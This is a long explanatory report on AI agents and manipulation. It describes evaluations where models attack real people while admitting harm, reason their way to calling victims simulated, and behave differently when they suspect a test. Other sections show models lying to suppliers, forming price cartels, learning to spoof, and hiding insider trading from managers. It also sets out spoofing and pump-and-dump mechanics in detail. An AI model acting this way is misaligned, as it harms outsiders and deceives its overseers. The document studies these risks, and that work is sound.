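The agent's reasoning was inconsistent about whether its targets were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes it as concluding that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but it still treated the developers there as part of the exercise.

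### Replaying the incident

AISI then tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known more about the maintainer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues took the agent's working notes from just before it submitted the malicious code, added statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Another program simulated the websites' responses, so nothing reached the real internet. The researchers also gave the model the same notes and asked it directly whether attacking would cause harm.

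After the researchers added around four pieces of evidence about the victim, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. It still continued the attack every time, even with 16 pieces. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only 3 of 25 attempts.

Mythos 5 often justified itself by claiming that the maintainer was simulated, sometimes on very weak grounds. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers keep such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. Five of the six other models they compared also often attacked in situations where, when asked, the models said an attack would harm real people.

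The maintainer in the replay was simulated, so a model that noticed this could attack without endangering anyone, and one that suspected a test of its ethics had a reason to behave well. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often. They also thought awareness of being tested might partly explain why the newer Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they knew they were being tested. But the gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions is harder to dismiss, because both came from the same notes.

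Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling its model's use of invented people "a severe form of dishonesty".

AISI wanted to know whether its agents could solve an exercise, and the maintainer mattered to the agent only because he or she could approve the code. By contrast, the attack on Shambaugh targeted his reputation after he had refused, and the campaign planned against the Uyghur journalists was meant to harass them. The person targeted may find the difference hard to see, because having several strangers demand the same thing feels much the same whatever their reason.

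### A false tip with no opponent

An agent can also do something that resembles harassment when it has no opponent. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In July, one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

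The false tip that Anthropic's Claude sent to the police was not harassment, because no initiator wanted anyone investigated and nobody had got in the agent's way. Sending a false tip to get a former partner investigated would be an attack on that person, and repeated tips could amount to harassment. Whatever the sender intends, a false tip can still waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. The police marked Claude's tip as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable".

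## Manipulating the price of a security

The remaining use on LoPucki's list is manipulating securities prices. A security is a tradable investment, such as a share or a bond. An agent that manipulates a security's price may have to fool human investors, much as a fake reviewer fools shoppers, or it may only have to fool other trading programs.

Manipulating a price means pushing it away from the level that honest trading would produce, usually to trade at the false price. But nobody can observe the honest level, and honest trading moves prices too. If a pension fund buys 100,000 shares in a small company because they look cheap, the price may rise by 5%. A manipulator could place the same orders to create excitement and then sell.

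Kyle and Viswanathan (2008), in *How to Define Illegal Price Manipulation*, point out that US law does not explicitly define the term. They would call a trading strategy illegal only if the trader intends a scheme that both makes prices a worse guide to where people should invest and makes it harder for others to trade when they want to reduce their risk. The pension fund's trading would be legal under this definition even if it made a large profit, because buying an underpriced share brings its price closer to what the company is worth.

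Other scholars doubt that intent is a good basis for the rules. Donald's *Regulating Market Manipulation through an Understanding of Price Creation* calls intention and the "artificiality" of a price vague and difficult measures, and proposes that regulators study which securities and market conditions make manipulation easiest. Yadlin's *Is Stock Manipulation Bad?* argues that some manipulators are telling other investors something they believe. An investor who thinks a share is cheap but can't afford many of them might trade conspicuously so that others examine it. This defence doesn't apply to someone who urges others to buy while secretly selling.

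### Three ways to move a price

*Stock-Price Manipulation* (Allen and Gale, 1992) divides manipulation into three kinds. Action-based manipulation changes what a company does, information-based manipulation uses false news or rumours, and trade-based manipulation uses only buying and selling. In an action-based case from 1901, managers of the American Steel and Wire Company sold its shares short, meaning they borrowed shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less. They then closed the company's mills, and the price fell from about $60 to $40. After buying the shares back, they reopened the mills.

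An agent can spread rumours if it has social media accounts and trade if it has a brokerage account, but it would need some power over the company to close a mill.

Trade-based manipulation can make money only if somebody else buys between the manipulator's purchases and sales, or if selling moves the price less than buying did. Suppose a trader's purchases push a share from $10 to $11, at an average cost of $10.50. If selling the shares pushes the price back down in the same way, the trader receives $10.50 on average and loses the trading fees.

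Allen and Gale showed mathematically that a trader can profit by buying shares to push up the price and then selling them, even when every investor is rational. Other investors can't tell whether the buyer knows something they don't. If they think it's possible, they may pay more for the share, and a buyer who knows nothing can sell to them at a profit. *Stock Price Manipulation, Market Microstructure and Asymmetric Information* (Allen and Gorton, 1991) gives a reason why buying might move a price more than selling. People often have to sell because they need cash, but they can usually choose when to buy. A purchase at an unusual time is therefore more likely than a sale to come from someone with inside knowledge, so the market reacts more strongly to it. These models show that such manipulation can be profitable, but they don't measure how often it happens.

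### Pump-and-dump

A pump-and-dump scheme combines trading with false information. Suppose someone buys 400,000 shares in an obscure company at $0.50 each, for $200,000. An agent with a few dozen personas then spreads a rumour that a large competitor is about to take the company over. As the price rises, the manipulator gradually sells all the shares, at an average of $0.85. The profit before costs is

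400,000 × ($0.85 − $0.50) = $140,000.

If the campaign cost $5,000, the gain per share that it needed to pay for itself was

$5,000 ÷ 400,000 = $0.0125,

or 1.25 cents.

When the takeover doesn't happen, the price returns to $0.50. If the people who bought the 400,000 shares still hold them, they have lost a total of $140,000, the same amount the manipulator gained. Some of them may have sold to later buyers, who then bear the loss instead. Someone who owned shares before the rumour and kept them throughout neither gains nor loses.

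If an agent cut the cost of the campaign from $5,000 to $500, the break-even gain would fall from 1.25 cents to 0.125 cents, which makes little difference when the price rises by 35 cents. The manipulator would still need $200,000 for the shares and enough people who believed the campaign to buy them all. An agent would help more if it could find believers that a human-run campaign would have missed.

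Manipulators prefer thinly traded shares, which few people buy or sell on a normal day. A few hundred eager buyers would soon use up the shares on offer at the current price and have to pay more, whereas the same number would make no visible difference to Apple's share price. Few analysts follow thinly traded companies, so a false rumour may also last longer. *Price Manipulation, Dynamic Informed Trading* cites a 2006 study by Aggarwal and Wu, which found that manipulation seemed to have declined on the main exchanges but remained a serious problem elsewhere, especially in over-the-counter markets, where traders deal with each other directly.

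Thin trading also makes it hard for the manipulator to sell 400,000 shares without driving down the price, so the fake enthusiasm has to persuade real victims to buy them.

### Spoofing and wash trading

Spoofing misleads other traders with orders instead of rumours. An exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. In the example below, a spoofer is offering 500 shares at $10.03.

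| Price | Order | Shares before the fake order | Shares after the fake order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10.03 | Sell (the spoofer's real order) | 500 | 500 |
| $10.02 | Sell | 300 | 300 |
| $10.01 | Sell | 200 | 200 |
| $9.99 | Buy | 200 | 200 |
| $9.98 | Buy | 300 | 6,300 |
| $9.97 | Buy | 400 | 400 |

The spoofer could sell the 500 shares immediately to the buyers at $9.99 and $9.98, for a total of $4,992. Instead, the spoofer places an order to buy 6,000 shares at $9.98. This order is unlikely to go through, because anyone who wants to sell will sell to the buyers at $9.99 first. But other traders now see orders to buy 6,900 shares and only 1,000 for sale. Expecting the price to rise, they buy the shares at $10.01 and $10.02, and then the spoofer's 500 shares at $10.03, for $5,015. The spoofer then cancels the fake order. The traders who paid $10.03 can now resell their shares for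 at most $9.99.

The spoofer made an extra $23 and took a risk, because somebody with a lot of shares to sell might have accepted the fake order. Such small gains add up only if the spoofer repeats the trick many times, which a program can do easily. People do it too. Finance Magnates' *This Medical Resident's "Fast Trading" Strategy Just Cost Him Over $500K* describes allegations by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) against a doctor in training. He allegedly used fake orders to sell a share short at over $208, then bought it back for less minutes later. After brokers restricted or closed some of his accounts, he allegedly traded through accounts in relatives' names.

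Firms that trade continuously cancel orders whenever the price moves, so a spoofer's record can look like an honest trader's. The difference is that the spoofer intended to cancel from the start.

A wash trade is a trade with oneself. Suppose one person controls two accounts and uses the first to offer 100 shares at $10.00, a price between the highest bid and the lowest asking price in the table. The person then buys them with the second account. The public record shows a sale of 100 shares at $10.00, although the shares still belong to the same person. If the person trades the shares between the accounts 200 times, the record shows 20,000 shares traded.

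Wash trades can also raise the price, but this gets expensive if other people are selling. Before the two accounts can trade at $10.03, they have to buy the 500 shares that others are offering at $10.01 and $10.02. In a market with hardly any sellers, they have few shares to buy first.

### Traders who learn from orders

The computer scientists Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman tested spoofing in a simulated market in 2017. Some of their simulated traders ignored the order book. Others used a method called heuristic belief learning, which *Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation* (2019) describes in detail. These traders use recent orders to estimate the chance that someone will accept an offer at each price, then choose the price where the possible gain multiplied by that chance is highest.

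For example, take a buyer who thinks a share is worth $10.10. The chances in this table are invented, but they show how fake buy orders can raise what the buyer offers:

| Offer | Gain if accepted | Chance before spoofing | Expected gain | Chance after spoofing | Expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10.00 | 10 cents | 40% | 4.0 cents | 10% | 1.0 cents |
| $10.03 | 7 cents | 70% | 4.9 cents | 40% | 2.8 cents |
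| $10.05 | 5 cents | 80% | 4.0 cents | 70% | 3.5 cents |

Before the spoofing, the buyer's best offer is $10.03. A large block of unfilled buy orders makes it look as if low offers keep failing, so the buyer raises the offer to $10.05. The buyer still values the share the same and isn't trying to predict its price.

In Wang and Wellman's simulations, a spoofer could push prices in the direction it wanted when some traders learned from the order book. Spoofing also generally reduced the other traders' total benefit from the market. When the researchers let traders change their strategies in response, fewer used the order book, but in most versions of the market some still did because it contained enough genuine information to be worth reading. Those markets therefore remained open to spoofing.

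The result depends on which simulated traders the researchers put in the market. *Learning to simulate realistic limit order book markets from data* (2022) points out that researchers can't easily check whether a mix of traders is realistic, because exchanges don't publish who placed each order or what strategy that trader followed. The simulations explain how spoofing can survive among traders who know about it, but researchers can't use them to estimate how much it costs real investors.

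### False news

False news has moved the whole US stock market. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within about two minutes, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by more than 140 points, or about 1%. The companies in the S&P 500, a broader index, lost about $136 billion in value. Prices recovered within about five minutes, after the Associated Press and the White House denied the story.

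On 22 May 2023, accounts on Twitter spread a picture of black smoke beside a building and claimed there had been an explosion near the Pentagon. The picture was probably AI-generated. One of the accounts had a blue tick and posed as a feed from Bloomberg, the financial news company. The Dow fell by about 80 points, or a quarter of a percent, between 10:06 and 10:10 a.m., and had recovered by 10:13.

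The second fall was much smaller, but this doesn't mean that AI-generated pictures are less convincing than text. The 2013 post came from a real news agency's own account, whereas impostors posted the 2023 picture, and local firefighters quickly denied the story. In both cases prices moved before most people could have checked the story, probably because trading programs reacted to the headlines or to each other.

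Nobody has shown that the people behind either hoax traded on it. A hoax about a single company is better evidence that lying can make money. In August 2000, a student named Mark Jakob sent out a fake press release saying that the chief executive of the technology company Emulex had resigned and that the SEC was investigating the company. The shares lost more than half their value within minutes, before Nasdaq halted trading. Jakob, who had sold Emulex shares short, made about $240,000 and later went to prison. An agent could write hundreds of fake press releases, but news services and investors would soon learn to distrust them.

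### What the law bans

Several overlapping provisions of US law ban manipulation. Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 bans a series of trades that makes a security look actively traded, or moves its price, if the purpose is to get others to buy or sell. Another part of Section 9 bans wash trades made to create a misleading appearance of activity. Section 10(b) is broader and bans any manipulative or deceptive device that breaks the SEC's rules. The most important of these rules, Rule 10b-5, covers fraudulent schemes and false statements about facts that matter to investors. It would cover spreading an invented takeover rumour and then selling.

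Congress added a ban on spoofing to the commodities laws in 2010, defining spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the trade goes through. The ban covers futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. It doesn't cover ordinary shares, so the SEC prosecutes spoofing in shares under the Exchange Act. In 2015, Michael Coscia became the first person convicted under the ban. His program placed large orders and cancelled them within a fraction of a second, earning him about $1.4 million in under three months.

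The EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers all these methods in one definition. It bans trades, orders and other behaviour that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It also bans fixing a price at an abnormal or artificial level. Traders have a defence if they show they had legitimate reasons and followed a practice the regulator accepts. Spreading false information is manipulation if the person knew, or should have known, that it was false or misleading. The regulation specifically mentions automated orders that give a misleading impression of supply or demand. A separate EU law has applied similar bans to crypto-assets since December 2024.

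The US provisions depend more on the trader's intent, while the EU definition depends more on the likely effect on the market. This difference matters when a program chose the trades, because prosecutors may struggle to prove intent.

### Fake trading in crypto tokens

The clearest cases of automated manipulation involve cryptocurrencies. Fortune (2024) reports that independent analysts thought half or more of the trading on offshore crypto exchanges might be inflated.

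In 2024, the FBI created a cryptocurrency token called NexFundAI, with a website promising buyers a share of the profits from investments in AI start-ups. People posing as its promoters then looked for a market maker willing to fake trades. In ordinary markets, a market maker is a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell a security and earns money from the difference between the two prices. In crypto, a token's issuer often pays the market maker a monthly fee.

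One of the firms they approached was CLS Global, based in the United Arab Emirates. In its complaint, the SEC (2024) quotes an employee saying that the firm's algorithm "does basically self-trades, buying and selling". The trades came from several crypto wallets, so they looked like the work of different people. For $4,000 a month, CLS Global generated over half a million dollars of fake trading between 23 August and 18 September 2024. This was 98% of all trading in the token, which implies that genuine trading was only about $10,000. The fake activity evidently hadn't attracted many buyers by then.

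Fake trading cost much more than the monthly fee. The employee estimated that $200,000 of fake trades on Uniswap, a crypto exchange, might cost $30,000 in transaction and exchange fees. A more capable program might choose better trades, but it would still have to pay the exchange's fees.

In October 2024, prosecutors in Boston announced charges against 18 people and companies, including CLS Global and three other market makers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eighteen Individuals and Entities Charged in International Operation Targeting Widespread Fraud*, the authorities seized more than $25 million and switched off trading bots that had made fake trades in about 60 cryptocurrencies. One of the firms, MyTrade MM, had a dashboard where clients could choose how much fake trading they wanted each day. Its founder said the aim was to find other buyers and "make [them] lose money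 in order to make profit".

The charges also describe people faking a crowd of buyers by hand, much as a network of sock puppets fakes a crowd of people who share an opinion. Leaders of Saitama, a crypto company whose token was once worth $7.5 billion on paper, allegedly made many small purchases from different wallets. One of them explained that this would look like more buyers. They then allegedly paid market makers for fake trades and secretly sold their own tokens for tens of millions of dollars.

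Several of the defendants have since admitted guilt. CLS Global had to pay $428,059, and the court barred it from US crypto markets for three years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm Sentenced for Cryptocurrency "Wash Trading"*. The founder of Gotbit, a larger firm, received eight months in prison. Gotbit forfeited about $23 million and had to shut down, according to the department's *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm “Gotbit” and Founder Sentenced for Market Manipulation*. Clients had paid Gotbit tens of millions of dollars since 2018, so manipulation had been lucrative for years.

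The FBI used the same method with several more tokens. The IRS's *Ten foreign nationals charged in an international operation targeting cryptocurrency market manipulation* (2026) announced charges in March 2026 against ten people at four firms, including Gotbit. Two had already pleaded guilty and been sentenced. The indictments accuse the defendants of faking trades and planning to sell the tokens at inflated prices.

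These programs operated trading accounts on someone else's behalf, but the court papers describe them as algorithms that traded back and forth to reach a daily target, not as agents built on AI models. The trading required no language or judgement. The firms' employees did the persuading, including on the sales calls where the FBI caught them.

### Investment clubs on WhatsApp

Pump-and-dump schemes in shares depend much more on conversation. The FBI's *Fraudsters Target US Stock Investors through Investment Clubs Accessed on Social Media* (July 2025) warned of a slower version called ramp-and-dump and reported that complaints had at least quadrupled since 2024. Fraudsters secretly buy a large holding in a cheap share, then advertise an investment club on social media. Over weeks or months, they persuade members to buy the share, then sell their own once the price has risen.

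FINRA, which oversees US stockbrokers, warns in an *Investor Alert* that the organisers may begin by recommending a famous company and letting members make some money. Later they tell members which broker to use, how much of an obscure share to buy, and at what time and price. By following these instructions, the victims unknowingly push up the price. After the price crashes, the organisers often promise to win the money back if the victims send more.

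The security company Group-IB followed one such case. The organisers told victims to buy a Nasdaq-listed share at $24.79 on 6 November 2025. The price peaked at $27.87, 12.4% higher, and later fell to $14.27. Group-IB estimates that $1.5 million to $3 million of coordinated buying was enough to cause the rise, equivalent to 1,500 to 3,000 people investing $1,000 each.

That estimate is a rough guide to scale, but the victims may not have caused the whole movement. If only their buying had been holding the price up, the price should have fallen back to about $24.79 when they stopped, but it fell to 42% below that. Either the organisers had already inflated the price before November, or investors had other reasons to sell. Group-IB also sells protection against these schemes.

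U.S. authorities have treated the problem as large. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney Announces Recovery Of $19.5 Million For Victims* (2026) describes court action in June 2026 to recover the proceeds of schemes involving two Hong Kong companies listed on Nasdaq. The SEC (2026) suspended trading 13 times in the year to September over suspected manipulation of shares in companies based in Asia.

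Fraudsters also use AI as bait, which makes its role in price manipulation easy to exaggerate. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reports that hundreds of small investors lost more than $15 million in fake AI trading schemes. In another case, against a supposed trading platform called Morocoin and several related businesses, the SEC alleges that club organisers claimed to get their tips from AI-generated "signals". The alleged fraud consisted of taking deposits through fake platforms, which did not require the organisers to move the price of anything.

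| Use of software | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Trading bots that fake activity in crypto tokens | Proven: firms admitted it in court |
| Deepfake videos of well-known investors in adverts | Reported by FINRA and Group-IB, and alleged in the Morocoin case |
| Bots posing as members of investment clubs | Suspected: the FBI says that some members "may be bots or fake accounts" |
| AI agents running a whole pump-and-dump scheme | Feared, with no case among those described here |

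An AI agent would be well suited to running fake investment clubs. Group-IB found more than 20 WhatsApp accounts impersonating the same Australian economist, and accomplices in the clubs posted invented profits. An agent could pose as the economist and all the satisfied members, remember what each victim had said about their savings, and keep this up for months. The experiments on political persuasion suggest that conversation would work better than adverts. But the organisers would still need brokerage accounts and enough money to buy the shares first, and both leave records.

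### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins and costs 60 cents implies a 60% chance of victory. Journalists often quote these prices as forecasts, so someone might manipulate the prices to make a candidate look popular, even if the trades lose money. In the US, the federal commodities regulator oversees these markets, so the ban on spoofing can apply to them too.

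In a 2025 experiment, the economists Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi tested how long manipulation lasts by making random trades in 817 markets on Manifold, a website that uses play money. The effects faded but were still visible after 60 days. As with shares, markets with more traders and more activity were harder to manipulate. Traders might correct wrong prices faster if they could earn real money by doing so.

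Sirolly and colleagues at Columbia University estimated in 2025 that wash trading made up about a quarter of all trading over roughly three years on Polymarket, a market that uses real money. Many of the wash traders may have hoped that Polymarket would one day reward its most active users with its own cryptocurrency, and may not have wanted to mislead anyone about the odds.

Prediction markets also make action-based manipulation easy, because people can bet on outcomes that one person controls. In October 2025, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended a call with investors by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". People had bet on whether anyone would say those words during the call. Armstrong described it as a spontaneous joke, and nobody has shown that he made money from it. An agent that could post from a company's official account could settle some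 bets in the same way.

Before the 2024 US presidential election, a few Polymarket accounts bet about $30 million on Donald Trump, and his odds rose well above what the polls suggested. Many people suspected manipulation. Polymarket investigated and found that the accounts belonged to one French trader, who said he thought the polls were wrong. He had spread his bets over several accounts and moved the price, as a manipulator would, and he made tens of millions of dollars when Trump won.

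## Manipulation that nobody ordered

In most of the cases so far, somebody wanted other people misled. But an initiator can ask an agent only for profit, sales or votes, and the agent may deceive people because deception is an effective way to achieve that goal. The initiator may never find out, and may even have told the agent not to deceive anyone.

Suppose the bakery owner's agent posts a glowing review as a customer who doesn't exist. The owner's instructions could have been any of these:

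| The owner's part | Instruction |
| --- | --- |
| Order | "Post five reviews as happy customers." |
| Hint | "Get us to 4.8 stars by Friday. I don't need to know how." |
| Indifference | "Get us more customers." |
| Prohibition | "Get us more customers, but never pose as one." |

An owner who hints probably expects something improper and wants to be able to deny it. Indifference is harder to judge, because an indifferent owner might be delighted by fake reviews or might never have imagined them. An owner who notices a fake review and lets the agent carry on has begun to approve of it. If the operator told the truth, the attack on the Matplotlib maintainer fell between a hint and indifference, while the UK AI Security Institute had simply not told its agents to avoid deceiving outsiders.

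A developer may also give an agent conflicting signals by forbidding false claims in its instructions, then training the model to imitate whichever messages sold best, true or not.

### A trading program that taught itself to spoof

Some trading programs learn from scratch by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The program receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually favours actions that lead to a higher total. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tested whether such a program would discover spoofing when it was rewarded only for profit.

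The simulated market had 1,000 traders who traded on their own estimates of what a share was worth, and ten fast traders who predicted prices from the order book. The learning program could buy immediately, place buy orders just below the best existing offer, sell, cancel its orders or wait. Its reward was the money it made or lost when it sold its shares, minus a small fee for every message to the exchange.

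A fake order earns nothing by itself and costs the fee. But the program valued each action by

profit now + discount × profit expected afterwards.

Large buy orders made the fast traders bid more, so the program sold its shares at a better price. Over many attempts, part of that later profit counted towards the value of placing the orders. Byrd measured the result with a detector trained on deliberate spoofing, which scored a program's recent orders from 0 to 1:

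| Program | Average daily profit | Spoofing score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest strategy written by Byrd | $517 | 0.000 |
| Spoofing strategy written by Byrd | $48,627 | 0.842 |
| Learner that could only buy at once, sell or wait | $405 | 0.000 |
| Learner with every action | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| Learner with every action and a reduced reward for spoofing | $19,987 | 0.072 |

For the last program, Byrd multiplied the reward from each profitable sale by one minus the spoofing score, so a gain of $1,000 with a score of 0.9 counted as only $100. This nearly eliminated spoofing as the detector measured it. But the program still earned about fifty times as much as the one that couldn't cancel orders, and the fast traders still lost heavily. It may have found an honest strategy that required actions the simpler program didn't have, or a kind of manipulation that the detector missed. Byrd acknowledges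 that the method can only prevent behaviour the detector recognises.

### Benchmarks and silent collusion

In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (2023), Megan Shearer, Gabriel Rauterberg and Michael Wellman simulated a market in which a learning program traded normally but could also profit from holding a contract whose value depended on a benchmark. A benchmark is a published figure, such as a day's average trading price, that contracts use to calculate payments.

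For example, suppose the contract pays 10,000 times the day's average price. Overpaying by 5 cents on each of 1,000 shares costs the program $50. If those purchases raise the average by 2 cents, the contract pays an extra $200. Whoever held the other side of the contract would lose that $200, possibly without ever trading the share. In the experiment, the researchers didn't tell the program to manipulate anything, but it learned to accept worse results from trading because it gained more from the benchmark.

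Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that several programs can also learn to collude without exchanging messages. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, they simulated traders who all knew what an asset was worth. If everyone buys an underpriced asset aggressively, its price soon rises to the true value and nobody earns much, but if everyone holds back, they can all keep buying cheaply. Each trader was a program whose only reward was its own trading profit, yet the programs learned to hold back.

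They did so in two ways, depending on the market. In calm markets, the programs learned to trade aggressively after a price movement that suggested a rival had stopped cooperating, which made it unprofitable to stop. In noisier markets, a program would trade aggressively, lose money through bad luck and give up on the strategy, so it never learned that aggressive trading would have been profitable on average. All the programs made this mistake and profited from it.

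The programs' restraint makes prices less informative, though it isn't manipulation in the sense of misleading people, because nobody in this market lies. An initiator who examined one program's orders would see only a cautious trader.

### Messages written to win

Language models can learn from an audience in a similar way. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two competing messages, and twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, each chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model to produce messages like the one the majority chose. A second method also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of both messages.

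The models had instructions to be accurate. The sales prompt, for instance, called for a persuasive pitch "staying true to the provided description". But the simulated customers saw only the pitches, so an invented detail could win their votes with no risk of discovery. After training, one pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. A news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

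The table shows the results for the second training method. GPT-4o checked the sales messages for misrepresentation, and the messages in the other two tasks for figures that were not in the source material.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
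| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou's summary makes the effect sound larger than it was. They report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The 14% rise also amounts to only about three more misleading pitches per thousand. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those rounds it flagged the same number before and after training. The increase in invented figures in Qwen's social media posts is much more convincing because it was large and appeared in every round.

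The results also depend on the audience. The simulated people had biographies taken from fictional characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced these with plain profiles giving age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city, misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections still rose, but invented figures in election statements did not rise on average.

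El and Zou also tested whether real people shared the simulated customers' preferences. They showed 38 people pairs of pitches by Llama, and the participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. This closely matches the simulation, though the statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent even though each person made many of them. The participants can't have been responding mainly to lies, because few of the pitches contained any. Most of the improvement probably came from better writing, and the false claims appeared alongside it.

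Real customers can punish a false claim. If they receive a plastic case instead of a silicone one, they can return it and leave a one-star review. El and Zou suggest that training on real people's feedback might therefore produce less deception. That seems more likely for products than for politics, where a voter who believed an invented statistic has no purchase to return. A small marketing firm could use the technique, since one training run took an hour or two on a single graphics chip.

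### A year of running a vending machine

The AI testing company Andon Labs studies what more capable models do without task-specific training. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), its original test, a language model ran a simulated vending machine business. The most striking early failures involved confusion. In its worst run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as if its orders had arrived when they hadn't, searched for a support team that did not exist and announced that the business was closing.

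Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is harsher. A model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make money. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The model is told that it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance. In the Arena version, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email each other.

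As the models became better at business, many also became dishonest. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 on average, according to Futurism. Inc. reports that the model told a supplier it had much lower quotes from other distributors, which Andon Labs says it had made up, and that it organised a price cartel with its rivals in the Arena.

Results for later models were mixed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 took part in fewer cartels and made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, tested in June, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. According to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*, the model called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then pursued it as "market stabilization".

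Opus 5 followed in July. It earned its record balance of $11,182 while playing alone. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* confuses this test with the Arena, where models compete, and attributes the record to lies and to breaking 11 agreements with rivals. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 came second in the Arena with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. GPT-5.6 Sol had also broken a deal. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that it proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

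TechFeed also notes that Anthropic had just announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be right, because a model can be honest across a wide range of tasks and still lie in a negotiation where lying saves money.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers three models tested in September and compares them with earlier ones:

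| Model | Average balance when playing alone | Conduct in solo and Arena runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate deliveries, refused most refunds |
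| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented the number. In one run that clearly meets this standard, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. In another run, it told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price.

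Lying saved money there, but the most profitable model didn't lie. The models could also have made much more money honestly. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, around four times what GPT-6 Astra earned.

The newest result is from November. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and remembered details from the paper about it. It suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It ordered in small quantities, bargained weakly and came 12th.

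### Trading on an inside tip

In an earlier experiment, a model hid what it had done from the company it worked for. In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 act as a stock trader in a simulated firm. The model received messages that the firm was doing badly and needed better results, then a tip about a merger that wasn't yet public. It had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but it usually traded on the tip anyway and gave its manager a different explanation. Explicitly forbidding illegal trades made this behaviour much rarer.

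GPT-4 is long out of date, but newer models behaved similarly. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) reused the scenario with Llama 3.3 70B, which also concealed insider trading. Economists at the Bank of Italy ran a related test in 2024, *Chat Bankman-Fried*, in which they asked various models to play the head of a financial firm that could repay its debts with customers' money. Some models were far more willing to do this than others, and they generally responded to incentives such as higher expected profits and stricter regulation as economic theory would predict.

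### Whether the tests invite the behaviour

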